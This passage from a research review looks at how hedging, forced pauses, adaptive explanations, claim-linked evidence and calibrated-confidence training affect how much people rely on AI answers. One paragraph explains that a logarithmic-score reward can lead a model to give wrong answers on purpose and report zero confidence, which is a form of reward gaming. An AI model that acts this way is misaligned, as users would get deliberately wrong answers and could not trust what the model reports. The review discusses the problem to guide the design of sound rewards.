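| AI answers, half with general hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with no hedges. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on any of these measures, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weak.

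Since the AI was right half the time, rejecting right and wrong answers equally often would have left accuracy unchanged. The nine-point rise suggests that people mainly rejected wrong answers, and an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues also suggested this. The hedges were placed at random and gave no information about which answers were wrong, so they must have raised accuracy by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

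That group was about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers (75.7% and 73.6%), so seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with every answer.

People without the AI, shown in the bottom row, were the most accurate, and they took about half a minute less per question than those who saw unhedged answers. The hedges brought people back to roughly the accuracy they would have had without help. With a model that is usually right, the same caution would prevent fewer errors and take more time. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, which gives a company a reason to avoid such hedges.

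*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park with only six people, found that adding "I'm not sure" to an answer raised the rate at which people opened its source from 30% to 70%. People who opened the source adopted 58% of answers when it supported them and 16% when it was irrelevant. But half the answers were correct whether or not the source was relevant, so someone who rejected an answer because of its source could easily have been rejecting a correct one.

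### Making people commit or pause first

A designer can change when people see an answer instead of changing the answer itself. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, measures that interrupt quick decisions to make people think. One group had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only after clicking a button. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of them also saw the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain.

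The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
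| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance significantly but barely changed overall accuracy, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the published averages imply that people's accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing them to think would lower their overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%.

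A forced pause therefore suits decisions in which accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful. Even with the pause, people were far less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three versions did not differ significantly, so a designer could choose the least irritating one. People rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs.

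Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing functions were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to those who don't, on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and the substitute. For choosing the ingredient alone, the two groups' gains were similar (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the difference may be smaller than the full-task result suggests.

Committing to an answer first may protect people less when they are writing. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote replies to employees' questions with a model's help, using a company document as the source. Forcing functions improved the replies overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from the model's invented statements. Some people wrote a correct reply and then added the model's text to the end, even when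 the two conflicted, whereas a multiple-choice question would have made them choose one.

### Adapting help to the user's trust

Another approach is to intervene only when someone's trust is very high or very low. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, each person answered 30 questions. After each one, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI's next suggestion came with an explanation that supported it. If it was above 8, the suggestion came with a *counter-explanation*, a reason why it might be wrong. Palod and colleagues also tested arguments for and against an answer, but here people see only one side at a time.

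Most of the experiments used a simulated AI. In the last one, 60 people answered two-choice science questions with help from a small open model, Llama 3.1. Half of the people received the adaptive help. The table covers only questions on which the person at first disagreed with the model.

| Moment | Measure | Ordinary help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust below 5 | Right suggestions rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
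| Trust above 8 | Wrong suggestions accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Either | Final answer right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The researchers also added how often people rejected right suggestions to how often they accepted wrong ones. Across both kinds of moment, this total fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. Subtracting it from 100% gives the difference between how often people accepted right and wrong suggestions, which rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. This is a clear improvement by the standard set out above, though its size is uncertain because each group had 30 people.

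In the earlier experiments, explanations generally worked better when shown only at these moments than when shown every time, and always showing doctors supporting explanations made them less accurate. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

The method relies on users rating their trust after every answer and learning immediately whether the answer was right, but chatbot users seldom do either. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the course of the session, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings, and none of their methods detected very high or low trust well. A trust rating of 9 may also be sensible if the model is right 97% of the time, and a counter-explanation could then lead the user to reject a correct answer. A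 better rule would compare the user's trust with the model's accuracy on that kind of question.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Evidence can help people check whether an answer is right, and links to sources reduced overreliance in the later experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. The *PaperTrail* interface shows the evidence for each claim in an answer, and also marks claims that no paper supports and claims in the papers that the answer omits. In a study of the interface, research staff at NASA edited drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about Mars missions. They did one task with *PaperTrail* and another with ordinary links to source passages.

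| Measure | Ordinary links | Matched claims |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text, 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Usability fell significantly, as did trust, but reliance did not. Trust alone is therefore a poor measure of success.

The reliance score in *PaperTrail* measures how much participants edited a draft, with 1 meaning they left it unchanged and lower scores meaning more editing. Someone who corrected the only false figure in a draft would score almost 1, while someone who reworded every sentence but kept the false figure would score much lower. The results therefore show that people did not edit more, but not whether they corrected more errors. A better test would plant known errors in the drafts and count how many remained.

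### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Wording matched to a model's confidence is only as accurate as the confidence estimate it is based on, and the token probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used are often unavailable or distorted by post-training. Developers can instead train a model to state its confidence accurately.

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtract a penalty for misjudging it:

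reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of the error in a probability. With 95% confidence, a right answer scores 0.9975 and a wrong one scores −0.9025.

If the answer has a true probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. A model that is 70% likely to be right averages 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.43 if it states 95% and 0.45 if it states 50%. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*, and the payment rule that Sun, Li and colleagues used with people works on the same principle. Because an honest model averages *p*², it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

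The rule rewards discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose a model is 90% likely to be right on half its questions and 50% likely on the rest. If it stated 70% every time, it would be perfectly calibrated on average and earn 0.49 per question. It would earn 0.53 by stating 90% on the first half and 50% on the rest.

Some proper scoring rules, when added to a reward for accuracy, can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains this problem with the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. With that penalty, a model that is 50% likely to be right and honestly reports 50% confidence averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it scores 0 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence. Under the Brier score, the honest answer averages 0.25, so the deliberate wrong answer scores lower.

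*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards reduced accuracy compared with training for accuracy alone, mostly on harder questions. We would expect the loss there because, with the logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer raises the expected reward only when the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Even among rewards that don't encourage deliberately wrong answers, some tended to produce overconfident models and others underconfident ones. In theory, a proper scoring rule gives the highest expected reward for reporting confidence honestly, but training may not produce a model that does so.

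Researchers have developed several variations. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a reward that depends on how much risk a user will accept. Averaging this reward over all levels of risk, from 0 to 1, gives the same formula as above, so one stated confidence figure can serve both cautious and bold users. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model to state the confidence figure closest to its true chance of being right, by applying a version of the Brier score to the probabilities the model assigns to possible figures. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

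These methods need training questions with known answers, so they suit mathematics and short factual questions better than legal advice or long medical replies, where one sentence may be wrong and the rest right. They also improve only the calibration of the model's stated confidence, which helps only readers who understand that figure and act on it, so the calibration gap may remain for others.

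### Whether readers take stated confidence as intended

Readers respond to differences in wording, but the same phrase can have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by each of many phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
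| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The phrases fall in a sensible order, but the steps between them are uneven. Every published percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, chance could easily explain the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", though not the difference between "not sure" and "sure".

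Under the rule that Steyvers and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5's answers are marked "not sure" when its confidence is 0.65 or lower. Some of those answers are more likely right than wrong, so a reader who almost never relies on an answer marked "not sure" could reject answers that are probably correct. But people in the medical experiment gave the same answer as the AI about 73% of the time when the AI's answer began with a first-person hedge. Those answers came with an argument and sources, and people could check them before giving their own. The effect of "I'm not sure" therefore depends on what else the reader sees and can do.

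Readers also agree only moderately about how much each style of explanation should change their confidence, so wording that suits the average reader will mislead some. Steyvers and colleagues averaged each participant's confidence for each of the nine styles and correlated these averages between pairs of participants. The average correlation was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia.

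Percentages express confidence more precisely than phrases, but overstated percentages added to people's overconfidence in the experiment by Sun, Li and colleagues. Numbers may also have little effect. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence when it was uncertain made no significant difference compared with showing an explanation alone.

### Choosing and checking a remedy

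A team that wants to adopt one of these remedies could proceed as follows.

1. Measure the model's accuracy and the AUC of its confidence on questions that users actually ask. If the AUC is close to 0.5, matched wording can't help, because the model's confidence contains too little information about which answers are wrong.
2. Estimate how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, and find out what users can do when they are in doubt. Someone who can't check an answer or postpone a decision gains little from learning that it is doubtful.
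3. Choose a remedy that fits the problem. Matched wording suits a model that has useful confidence but doesn't show it. Linked evidence suits answers that users could check quickly, and a forced pause suits rare decisions with serious consequences.
4. Set any thresholds on one group of questions and people, then test them on another. Assign people at random to the current design, the remedy or a blanket warning, and include enough wrong answers in each group.
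5. Report how often people accept right answers and wrong answers separately, along with their calibration, their AUC and the time they take. Then recalculate the results for the model's normal accuracy, since a remedy that helps when half the answers are wrong may do harm when one in twenty is.
6. Repeat the test after a few weeks of use and whenever the model changes, because users may stop noticing a phrase and a new model may need different thresholds.

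The fourth step needs more people than most of the experiments described here had. Suppose people accept about 70% of answers, and a remedy widens the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by 10 percentage points. A comparison of two designs would need about 2,600 judgements, half of them on wrong answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. It would need more if each person made many judgements.
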